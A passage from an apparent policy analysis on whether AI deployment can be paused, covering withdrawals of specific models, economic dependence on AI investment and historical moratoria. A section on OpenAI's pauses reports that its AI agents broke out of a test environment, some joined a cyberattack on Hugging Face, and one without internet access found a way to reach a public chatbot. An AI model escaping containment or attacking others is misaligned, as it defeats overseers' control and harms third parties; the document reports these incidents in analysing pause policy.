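It is less clear when Maven itself stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", which would put the change in the first few months of the phase-out. That is hard to reconcile with earlier reports that software would have to be rebuilt and that certification would take a year or more. Sankar's statement in October gives no date, so it is consistent with either an early or a late change.

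Palantir may have been able to change the model inside Maven without certifying a whole new system, which would reconcile the accounts. The Pentagon also controls its own approvals and could hurry them. If it did, part of the time saved may have come from less testing, and problems could still appear later.

Both men said the change went well, but neither offered any measurements. Michael called it "great" and said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Sankar said there had been no operational impact. However, Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic during the dispute, and Palantir's business benefits when customers believe they can switch models easily.

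One official gave Vincent a less favorable account of AI at the Pentagon, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. The complaint is therefore about how the Pentagon lets its staff use AI, and gives little evidence about whether the new models are worse than Claude.

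### Comparing the three withdrawals

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | Four months | Three days | About eight months from contract to order |
| Depth of integration | Mostly light | Very light | Deep in some systems |
| Notice | None | None | Six months |
| Substitutes | Copilot, or ChatGPT through a VPN | Opus 4.8 and rival models | Several rival models |
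| Time until use stopped | About a day | Hours | About seven months |
| Outcome | Back after four weeks | Fable back after 19 days | Still excluded in October |

The cases fit the claim that AI is harder to withdraw when users have invested more around it. A system that users had built little around was withdrawn at once with little disruption to work, but where they had built a lot, staff resisted, contractors had to redo work, and the government missed its deadline by several weeks.

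The seven months are weaker evidence than they look because the Pentagon had allowed six of them from the start, and officials might have finished sooner with a shorter deadline. The notice may itself reflect how much the military had built, since an immediate ban would have disabled software it was using in a war. But the Pentagon's dispute was over contract terms, while the Commerce Department believed its order against Fable addressed an urgent security hole. That could explain the difference in notice even if the two systems had been equally embedded.

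The military's continued use of Claude in the conflict with Iran is better evidence. Officials had called the supplier a national security risk but kept using its product until they had a replacement. Small telecoms companies had also kept using Huawei equipment until they could replace it, which took years rather than the months the Pentagon needed. The Pentagon was faster because it had the money, could give orders to its own staff and could install most of the replacement without work on cell towers.

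None of these withdrawals was very costly, partly because skill in using AI and reorganised work mostly carry over from one model to another. Suppose the insurer gets benefits of 100 from its present model and would get 95 from the next best, and switching costs 3. Withdrawing the present model would then cost the insurer 8 (5 in lost benefits plus 3 for switching), whereas withdrawing every model would cost it 90 (100 in lost benefits less the salvage value of 10). The order against Fable did not strand Anthropic's data centres either, because the same computers could run Opus 4.8.

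### Nobody had to go without AI

In all three cases, people could turn to another AI system or get around the ban. Italian programmers had Copilot and VPNs, Fable's customers had Opus 4.8, and the Pentagon had a choice of willing suppliers. Like the withdrawals of older technologies, these cases therefore show only how disruptive it is to lose one product.

Two of the withdrawals were also short, and people had reason to expect them to be. Bertomeu and colleagues write that most observers thought ChatGPT would return to Italy, although nobody knew when. Anthropic told its customers on the first night that it was trying to restore access. A company that expects its tools back within weeks can postpone difficult work until then, rather than hire people to replace the tools as it might have to in a pause without an end date.

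Most of the measurements come from an unusual group, programmers who work in public. They adopted AI early and know how to get around a block, but they also still knew how to write code without help. An insurer that has dismissed its claims handlers, or a hospital whose younger doctors have always worked with AI, may have fewer people who can do the work without it.

Some Pentagon staff returned to older methods for a time. An official told Reuters that employees were in some cases searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Excel, a job Claude had done for them. But they could expect another model within months, so their managers had no reason to hire analysts or train anyone to do the job permanently without AI.

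## Does dependence on AI spending deter governments from a pause?

A general pause in AI deployment might threaten a country with recession, or its government might fear that it would, although neither Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT nor the United States' 19 days without Fable 5 did so. By late 2026, spending on chips and data centres was supporting growth in several large economies, and many people's savings depended on the shares of a few AI companies that had borrowed heavily. A finance minister could oppose a pause for these reasons even without any lobbying.

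### How a pause would reach the rest of the economy

A pause would probably reduce investment first. If a government halted the training of more capable models, AI companies would cancel some planned data centres, and builders, electricians and chip makers would lose the work. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%.

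Lower share prices would then reduce household spending. American consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the same quarter, although total wages, adjusted for inflation, had risen only 0.6% in a year. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) infers that richer households were spending their stock market gains. In *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn cites a Banque de France study that attributes about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025 to such gains.

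Debt could spread the damage from a pause to lenders that own no AI shares. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Bank of England estimates in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion. An operator that borrowed to build a data centre could also default on its loans if a pause left the cloud company renting it unable to pay.

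The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, credits AI investment with supporting world growth but calls its financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that such arrangements total just over $1 trillion, about two thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026).

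The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, was referring to this financing when she described "a world economy that is standing on one leg, on the AI leg", a remark that Wilkins (2026) quotes from CNBC in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*. But in the same interview she called recent falls in share prices orderly and unlikely to endanger the world economy, according to ifeng's *IMF总裁警告：AI这条腿一旦打晃，全球金融都要遭殃* (2026). In June, she had classed an AI bust among "low probability, very high impact risks", The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* reports.

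Pension savers are exposed to AI even if they never chose to invest in it. By Storm's figures, seven technology companies made up about 37% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in late 2025. If those seven lost 40% of their value and the rest held steady, a fund that tracks the index would lose about 15%. This somewhat overstates the exposure to AI, because the seven include Apple and Tesla.

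Finance experts disagree about how far losses would spread. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Darrell Duffie of Stanford argues that the feedback between providers and users of funding makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT replies, in effect, that when chip suppliers lend to their customers, more of the risk stays inside the industry and out of banks and pension funds. Parker's point holds for the suppliers' own loans, but the industry is also selling a large and growing volume of bonds to outsiders.

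### How much of American growth comes from AI?

Estimates of AI spending's share of economic growth range from three quarters to almost none. The highest comes from the investor David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, shows how such a figure can be reached. Information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about 76%. This counts all software and research, including spending unrelated to AI.

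Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to U.S. growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That would be 65% of the first quarter's growth but only 30% of the third quarter's, which BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports as 4.3%. AI's share of growth can therefore fall by half without any change in AI spending. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports a share of about a third, close to the lower of these two figures.

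Imports reduce the contribution much further. Gross domestic product (GDP) covers only what a country produces itself. If an American company spends $100 on servers and $90 of that goes to Taiwan, statisticians add $100 for investment and subtract $90 for imports, so GDP rises by $10. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Chinn finds that the two entries were about equal in the third quarter, so computers and software made almost no net contribution.

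That quarter may exaggerate the offset. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate that AI equipment imports subtracted about 1.5 points from growth, and explains that companies were rushing to import equipment before new tariffs took effect on 4 December. Chinn's figures also omit data centre construction, which employs American workers, though he found that including it for the years up to 2025 would not change the overall picture. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes a similar claim that AI added nothing to growth in 2025, because the claim leaves out buildings, non-computer equipment, and companies' spending on AI services, which the national accounts treat as investment.

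The American economy is thus less dependent on AI investment than Sacks's figure suggests, while some of the countries that supply it are more dependent. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, estimates that AI-related goods account for as much as 80% of the recent growth in world exports, according to ifeng. Much of the damage from an American pause could fall on Taiwan and South Korea, whose workers can't vote in American elections.

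### Forecasts of a pullback

Several economists have estimated what would happen if investors lost their enthusiasm for AI. Chinn assumes that share values fall by $3 trillion late in 2026 and do not recover, and that households cut their spending by 2.7 cents for every dollar they lose. Spending would then be $81 billion lower, a reduction equal to about 0.3% of American GDP. Consumption had grown 2.5% in the year to the third quarter, so on these figures it would still grow by about 2.1%.

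That leaves out the effect of share prices on consumption. The Banque de France study implies that if rising share prices had been adding about a percentage point a year to consumption growth, that point would disappear too once they stopped rising. Consumption would still grow, but noticeably more slowly, at about 1.1%.

Capital Economics also expects that an AI pullback would slow growth without causing a recession, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, puts the loss at about 0.3 percentage points of American growth. His colleague Stephen Brown expects a mild effect because developers would finish data centres they had already begun, much of the hardware is imported, and technology companies have hired few people they could now lay off.

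Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, considers a larger fall in share values, of $10 trillion. If households cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, they would spend $200 billion less. He calls this a heavy drag that probably would not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. He notes that half of the wealth lost in 2008 was in housing, which affects spending at least twice as much as shares do.

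| Source | What goes wrong | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics | AI investment pulls back | US growth 0.3 points lower |
| Chinn | Shares lose $3 trillion | US consumption lower by 0.3% of GDP |
| Bivens | Shares lose $10 trillion | US consumption lower by 0.65% of GDP |
| IMF | US shares fall 20% | World output 1.1% lower by 2028 |

Even if Shearing's and Bivens's effects were separate and arrived in the same year, they would subtract a combined 1 percentage point or so from growth. But none of the first three estimates includes a financial crisis. Chinn warns that disorderly markets would create uncertainty, which itself reduces spending, and he ends his forecast by saying he doesn't know what would happen.

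### Would the resources find other uses?

Yglesias (2026) argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that it is a basic mistake to subtract data-centre construction from GDP and conclude that growth would have been far lower without it. This calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, but the workers and materials would have been used elsewhere.

There is good evidence that AI has been taking resources from other projects. Baker writes that businesses in several parts of the country could not find construction workers, and that construction other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025. Home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Mortgage rates had risen by more than a percentage point in a year, and the Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world. A pause would probably relieve some of this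 pressure, and electricians who wire data centres can wire houses. But it takes time for cheaper mortgages to lead to new houses, and a factory that makes AI chips has no comparable other market.

The insurer's investment costs 60, and the starting threshold of 40 assumes that the people and materials it uses would otherwise have produced something equally valuable. If a third of them would have been idle, the real cost to society is 40, and going ahead is right as long as expected harm is below 60. The threshold therefore rises in a slump and falls when builders are scarce, as they were in 2026.

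Economic growth's dependence on AI spending has little to do with sunk costs. The growth comes from the data centres that companies are building this year, and if a government stops the next one, the company saves the cost of building it. Money already spent matters more for debt and share prices, because lenders and shareholders have paid for buildings and chips expecting later profits.

### An ordered pause is a different event

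All these forecasts describe a market retreat. Chinn says a change in the policy investors expect could trigger one, and Brown lists restrictions on data centres as a separate risk, but neither estimates the effect of a government order.

Investors in a retreat usually cut back by degrees, whereas an order can stop a whole class of projects at once. Imagine a country with a GDP of 1,000 that invests 20 a year in AI, half of it on imports. The direct effect on next year's GDP, before anyone finds other work, depends on how much investment remains:

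| Next year | AI investment | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep spending at the same level | 20 | 0 |
| Companies cut spending by a quarter | 15 | −2.5 |
| The government halts all of it | 0 | −10 |

A deployment pause could also undermine Brown's forecast of no recession. That forecast depends on growing demand from businesses and households, which he expects will lead developers to finish what they have begun. A pause would hold that demand down by law. A general withdrawal would go further and take away services that people already use. Forecasts of a market pullback don't include that loss, because the models keep running in a pullback.

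In other respects, an order to pause could do less damage than a retreat by investors. Investors abandon AI when they conclude that it will never earn what they hoped, but a pause with a believable end date only postpones the earnings. If a company worth 15 times its yearly profit lost six months' profit and then carried on as before, its value should fall by about 3%. If investors saw a one-in-five chance that the pause would never end and the company would become worthless, the fall should be about 23%. Much of the damage would depend on whether investors trusted the government to lift the pause. The fall in exposed Italian companies' shares during the ChatGPT ban suggests that they might not.

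A pause on development but not deployment would let companies keep selling access to existing models and use the income to service their debts. Unlike investors in a panic, a government can also choose when to act, let half-built data centres open, or guarantee some loans.

A government would order a pause to avert a danger, and that danger also has an economic cost. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could, at worst, erase several trillion dollars of GDP. In that scenario, insurers worsen a slowdown by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did with terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If such an event would cost $3 trillion and a pause would cost 1% of American GDP, or about $310 billion, the pause pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by a little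 over 10 percentage points. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the figure is a worst case, but a government that counts only the cost of a pause leaves out the losses it might prevent.

### What officials have said

The clearest sign that dependence affects policy is a warning Sacks gave in late November 2025, while he was still Trump's adviser. According to Asianet Newsable, he said a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and added, "We can’t afford to go backwards". He was citing a Wall Street Journal report that credited AI investment with nearly half of American growth in the first half of 2025.

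Storm goes too far in reading Sacks's remark as support for OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who had recently suggested that the company might need a government loan guarantee to pay for its investments. Futurism's *No Bailouts* reports that Sacks had already opposed a bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major AI developers and that others would replace any that failed. The day after he warned of a recession, he said he was puzzled that anyone could take the warning as support for a bailout. He wanted the investment to continue but was willing to let an individual company lose what it had sunk.

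In May 2026, Sacks conceded that polls might show AI to be unpopular, but wrote that stopping its progress would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He had left his White House post by then but still belonged to the president's council of science advisers, according to Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*. Bove adds that at a meeting with technology executives and lawmakers toward the end of his time as adviser, Sacks attacked efforts to slow AI because they would damage growth.

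These statements show that growth was used as an argument against slowing AI, but they do not show that it decided policy. Fortune (2026) quotes Sacks in January giving a different reason for opposing state AI laws, which was that 1,200 different laws might make the country lose "the AI race". He might well have opposed a pause even if AI investment had been small. Yglesias thinks the growth figures explain why the Trump administration sided so strongly with the industry instead of reassuring people about matters such as electricity prices, but he offers this as his impression.

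Some officials who worry about dependence are still open to regulation. A month before her remark about one leg, Georgieva said that the risks of AI might exceed its opportunities without adequate safeguards, and backed a mixture of self-regulation and input from key governments, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026). In its November report, the Bank of England likewise warns about AI debt as well as the difficulty of controlling AI agents and the growing cyber risk to banks.

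### Lobbyists and new shareholders

AI companies have the money and the motive to make the growth argument to governments. More firms now lobby on AI-related issues, according to the World Bank's count, but that count is weak evidence of whether they succeed. Friar's suggestion is a rare public example of a company raising its financing needs with the government, and the administration publicly rejected the idea of a bailout.

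Stock market listings may change the politics more, because they give more people a share of the industry. SpaceX, which is raising billions of dollars for AI chips, went public in June 2026 at a value of $2 trillion, and Anthropic followed in November. While a company is private, a ban mainly hurts its founders, staff and early investors. Once index funds hold its shares, a ban also hurts millions of savers, including many voters who don't think of themselves as having an interest in AI.

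A stock market listing also gives a company reason to cooperate with Washington, as Anthropic did in June, because an open dispute is hard to explain to investors. Anthropic's shares fell within days of its listing, as technology shares dropped around the world. The Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week and then recovered part of it. By Chinn's rule, a lasting loss of that size would reduce American consumption by about $108 billion, or 0.35% of GDP. The kind of loss in share values that officials fear from a pause can therefore happen without one.

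The government might also become an owner. Ma (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to give the public 50% of AI companies, that Trump has hinted at support for federal stakes, and that Sacks opposes the bill. If the state owned half of the insurer's system and its finance ministry counted the income from that stake on top of the benefits to society, the state would stop the system only if harm exceeded 135 instead of 90. This is the same threshold as for the government that favours owners. But a half-owner has more say over how a company is run, and could press for a halt without first passing a law.

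### Restrictions and public opinion

Dependence on AI spending does not seem to reliably deter governments from restricting AI, since Washington remained willing to do so as investment grew. In June 2026, little more than a month after Sacks compared stopping AI to halting the economy, the government forced Anthropic to shut off its two leading models. The order came at the height of the investment boom, in the same month that SpaceX went public and Alphabet completed an $85 billion share offering.

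The order is good evidence that dependence does not prevent narrow restrictions, but poor evidence about a general pause, because it affected two products from one company and left the data centres running. The danger had also grown as the models became better at hacking, and this increase may have outweighed any growth in the government's reluctance to act.

Voters are a further check on the industry's influence. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The question did not mention any financial cost, so people who think AI is moving too fast may still object to a pause that shrinks their pensions.

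The boom may be creating some of this opposition. In Baker's figures, shareholders have done well while wages have barely risen, mortgages have become more expensive and builders have put up fewer homes. People who own few shares bear those costs and get little of the gain, so the argument that AI drives growth may not persuade them. Residents near new data centres have more immediate complaints, and the backlash has already led some states to reconsider tax breaks.

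Sanders called for a moratorium on building data centres in December 2025. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, was also seeking a pause on new data-centre construction in her state. Texas has a great deal to lose from such a pause. It would not affect existing models or their users, but it would stop construction, which is the part of AI investment that keeps most of its money and jobs in the state. Hinojosa had not yet taken office, so whether she will accept those losses is still unknown.

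## Is a pause easier early or late, and which kinds of pause remain possible?

A state that halts data-centre construction now gives up far more than it would have five years ago, but it also knows far more about AI. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this trade-off in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the motor car. When cars were new, a British royal commission thought their most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

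The insurer can face both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose its system's actual harm is 70, but everyone at first estimates it at 20.

| | Before investing | Halfway | After investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping threshold | 40 | 65 | 90 |
| Estimated harm if evidence comes slowly | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| Estimated harm if evidence comes quickly | 20 | 70 | 70 |

Whether a pause is easier early or late depends on which grows faster, the evidence or the investment. If evidence comes slowly, the estimate is below the threshold at every stage, so nobody has a good reason to stop, and society ends up with a net loss of 30 (100 − 60 − 70 = −30). If it comes quickly, the insurer stops halfway and the loss is 25.

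### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1974, biologists paused some work on a technology they had just developed, which joined DNA from different organisms. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. That July, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until an international meeting could assess the danger. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in later years, when the feared accidents had not happened.

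The moratorium lasted about seven months, affected a small number of laboratories and interrupted no product in use. Genentech, the first company to build a business on the technique, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. The biologists did not know whether the danger was real, but stopping disrupted so little that they could do it without knowing. Collingridge's dilemma is a smaller obstacle to a short early pause than to an early ban, because the pause only delays the work.

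### The case for pausing soon

Leading AI companies now have more to lose from a pause than they once did. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, a page by a group that campaigns for an international pause, argues that such a pause gets harder to win the longer people wait, because more money goes into possible uses of AI and into lobbying against restrictions. The stock market listings of 2026 support this argument, since they gave many more savers a stake in the industry.

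Some supporters of an early pause add that AI able to do most human work would be too profitable for anyone to stop. This argument applies even if nobody has sunk any money. If the benefits of the insurer's system doubled to 200, the threshold would rise from 40 to 140 before the investment and from 90 to 190 after it. Part of that rise is a good reason to continue, because society would lose more by stopping. The rise obstructs a justified pause only when the people who benefit can ignore the harm or continue because they underestimate it.

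An international pause would also take a long time to arrange, and PauseAI expects the path from protest to treaty to take years. If sales of AI computing power keep doubling every nine months, companies will be buying more than six times as much each quarter by the time a treaty that takes two years to negotiate comes into force. Narrower restrictions can take effect much faster. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours of an order, but that order covered only one company's products and didn't require persuading China to impose a matching restriction.

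Enforcement may also get harder, because a secret project needs fewer people as AI takes over more research, and fewer chips as methods improve. PauseAI wants to police a pause by tracking chips, and accepts that limits on better algorithms would be harder to enforce. Its proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, as well as any expected to surpass GPT-4. Such a limit would have stopped a handful of projects in 2023, but in 2026 it would stop the next model of every leading company.

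Supporters also argue that a first pause would make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have built the systems needed to carry them out. Covid-19 is a mixed precedent. Governments learned how to get vaccines made quickly, but lockdowns also created organised opposition to further restrictions. Experience with a first pause would make later ones easier to carry out, but whether people accepted them would depend on what they thought of the first.

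### The case for waiting

Others who want a pause eventually oppose one now because they think it may be usable only once. This is most plausible for a company acting alone. If it is six months ahead of its rivals and stops for four, it will have only a two-month lead when its models become more dangerous. An agreement that stopped all the leading companies would not reduce any company's lead. One pause does not have to exhaust political support for another, either. The US government paused funding for some risky virus research in 2014, 40 years after the moratorium on DNA experiments.

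A pause that proved needless might still discredit the next one. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed Berg's letter and later regretted it. Yet the moratorium left little lasting resentment, probably because it had cost so little. A needless pause that shrank people's pensions would cause more. The risk of backlash is a reason to keep an early pause short and cheap, but only a weak reason to postpone it.

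A later pause would give safety researchers better tools. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). But the same tools speed up the development of dangerous systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its software, and that the company's engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Researchers who wait for better models may have less time to use them. A pause can also make exceptions for safety research. PauseAI would allow approved training runs, and OpenAI gave safety work priority when it restarted its own systems in August.

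Support for a pause may grow once people have seen AI do harm. Accidents in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to stop some of its training, and led its chief executive and Anthropic's to call for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The accidents had much less effect on President Trump, who agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

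Job losses might persuade more voters to support a withdrawal, but waiting for them is a bad idea because they would also make withdrawing more expensive. Once the insurer has dismissed its claims handlers, its stopping threshold rises from 90 to 105. A halt to training would avoid that expense, but it would not bring the jobs back.

### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

Even a well-supported pause might create danger when it ends. If companies stopped training new models but chip makers carried on, chips would accumulate and improve, creating what is known as a hardware overhang. When the pause ended, companies could suddenly train much larger models. A sudden leap could be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have less time to learn about each generation of models before the next arrived.

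PauseAI quotes an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which means it grows by about a third in one year and 16-fold in ten. In a short pause, growth in the number of chips would matter more. At the present rate, the computing power that companies buy each quarter multiplies by about two and a half in a year.

The land speed record is the closest precedent for rapid catch-up after a pause. It rose steadily until 1939, then hardly moved until 1963, apart from one new record in 1947. During that time, the world's air forces developed the jet engine. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record rose quickly for two years, though not quite to where the pre-war trend pointed. Few other technologies show this pattern in several hundred charts of past progress. For example, when the United States lifted its ban on alcohol in 1933, Americans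 drank less than they had before the ban, although industry in general had become much more efficient.

Precedents are scarce partly because governments seldom stop a technology and then lift all restrictions on it. The DNA moratorium, for example, gave way to guidelines. The record-breaking cars were also an unusual case because their builders bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so engines improved whether or not anyone was racing. AI companies, by contrast, are the main buyers of AI chips, and if a pause made them buy fewer, chip makers would have less money and less reason to improve the chips.

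Whether companies bought fewer chips would depend on the kind of pause. If they had to stop training but could keep serving customers, they might go on buying chips almost as fast as before, and could use them for training as soon as the pause ended. A withdrawal of all AI would end most purchases, and the existing chips would be obsolete within a few years. A pause on training alone would therefore waste less investment than a full withdrawal, but leave a larger overhang of computing power.

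A gradual restart would address much of the overhang problem. After its first pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones. A government could do something similar with an adaptive speed limit. The overhang is a stronger reason to plan how a pause will end than to avoid starting one.

### What each kind of pause would strand

Whether a pause is easier early or late depends on the kind of pause, because each kind destroys different investments. The table shows the cost to society of a permanent halt for two insurers, one that already uses AI and one that has spent half its money. It leaves out the harm avoided and the value of any better models that would have followed.

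| Kind of pause | Already using AI | Halfway through investing |
|---|---|---|
| Development pause | 0 | 0 |
| Halt to new deployments | 0 | 65 |
| Withdrawal of one model, with a good substitute | 8 | Up to 8 |
| Withdrawal of all AI | 90, or 105 if the staff have gone | 65 |

Neither insurer would lose anything it has built in a development pause, because existing models would keep running. AI companies would bear the losses, since their shareholders have paid for models that do not exist yet, but the companies could still use some of their equipment. In September 2026, OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Chips freed from training could have served those customers. In a longer pause, demand for existing models might stop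 growing and leave some chips idle.

A halt to new deployments is hardest on businesses at the bottom of the J-curve. The insurer halfway through would give up 70 and recover 5. It would lose much less in a temporary halt, since it could keep what it had built and finish later. An insurer that already used AI might welcome the halt, which would protect it from new competitors, much as strict lead limits protected large refiners from small ones. The halt could also be unfair, because it would exempt the earliest and perhaps least careful adopters.

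When a good substitute exists, withdrawing one model mainly wastes the work of fitting and testing it. That took the Pentagon about seven months in its most difficult systems and Fable 5's users hardly any time. Such a withdrawal remains possible even late, and it may be getting easier as AI reduces the work of rewriting software.

Past investment obstructs a withdrawal of all AI more than any other kind of pause, because nearly everything built for AI, from the chips to the new approval processes, would lose its use. Withdrawing AI from a single task may still be practical, as long as people remember how to do the work and the old method is good enough. For example, a government could forbid AI from making final decisions on insurance claims but let insurers keep using it for everything else.

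### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's halts in 2026 came at an earlier stage than any of these withdrawals, before customers had built anything on the models. Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that in July thousands of the company's AI agents broke out of their closed test environment, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models for two weeks. When it described the pause on 18 August, many other jobs were still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring would need roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

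On 20 September, an agent that should have had no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, this time until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. In September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

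Nobody outside the company had much reason to object to these halts. The shelved model is stronger evidence because OpenAI had already paid to train it and could have sold it. The loss was limited, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and may have reused some of the work. The training pauses lasted two weeks or less, so they are weak evidence of whether a company with so much invested would stop for a year.

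They were also voluntary. In its published safety policy, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model at the highest level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level in its ability to hack. It tightened monitoring and had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. The launch may have been safe, but OpenAI stood to gain from it and also judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

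### Anthropic's proposal for a verified pause

In June 2026, eight days before the government ordered it to cut off its newest models, Anthropic proposed that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. The proposal applies only if several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stop under the same conditions and each can check that the others have stopped.

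These terms address the main drawback of stopping alone, which is that rivals catch up. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that a company that stopped alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI paused in the summer, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. These positions are consistent, but a promise to stop when everyone else does requires nothing of a company until everyone else agrees. Nolan notes that Anthropic had filed to go public only a week before the proposal, which made some observers suspect it of seeking publicity.

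According to Siddiqui, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies. OpenAI has also promised to support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) answers that governments that kept to such an agreement could not force a large, powerful state to do the same. It also argues that an effective pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing. The objection is strong against a permanent ban on all advanced AI, but weaker against a pause of some months by a few companies in the United States and China if both governments wanted one, which the American president currently does not.

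Sunk investment has little to do with this disagreement, because companies and countries would fear losing a race even if they could recover every dollar. But what they have built does affect how inspectors could check a pause. PauseAI argues that large training centres are hard to hide because they need special buildings and a great deal of power. In a development pause, though, the centres would stay open to serve customers, and inspectors would have to tell whether the chips inside were doing that or training the next model. Being able to use the same chips for both makes a development pause less expensive, but it also makes cheating easier to conceal.

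### Models that nobody can recall

Inspection and withdrawal are harder still for open-weight models, whose makers publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone can download and run it. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen want to restrict these models before they become embedded. Their proposals include barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

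The chairmen's main precedent is Huawei. Another House committee warned about its equipment in 2012, but small telecoms companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. Collingridge's dilemma does not explain that delay very well, since the warning came while removal would still have been fairly cheap. The buyers had little reason to act on the warning, and the government did not require them to.

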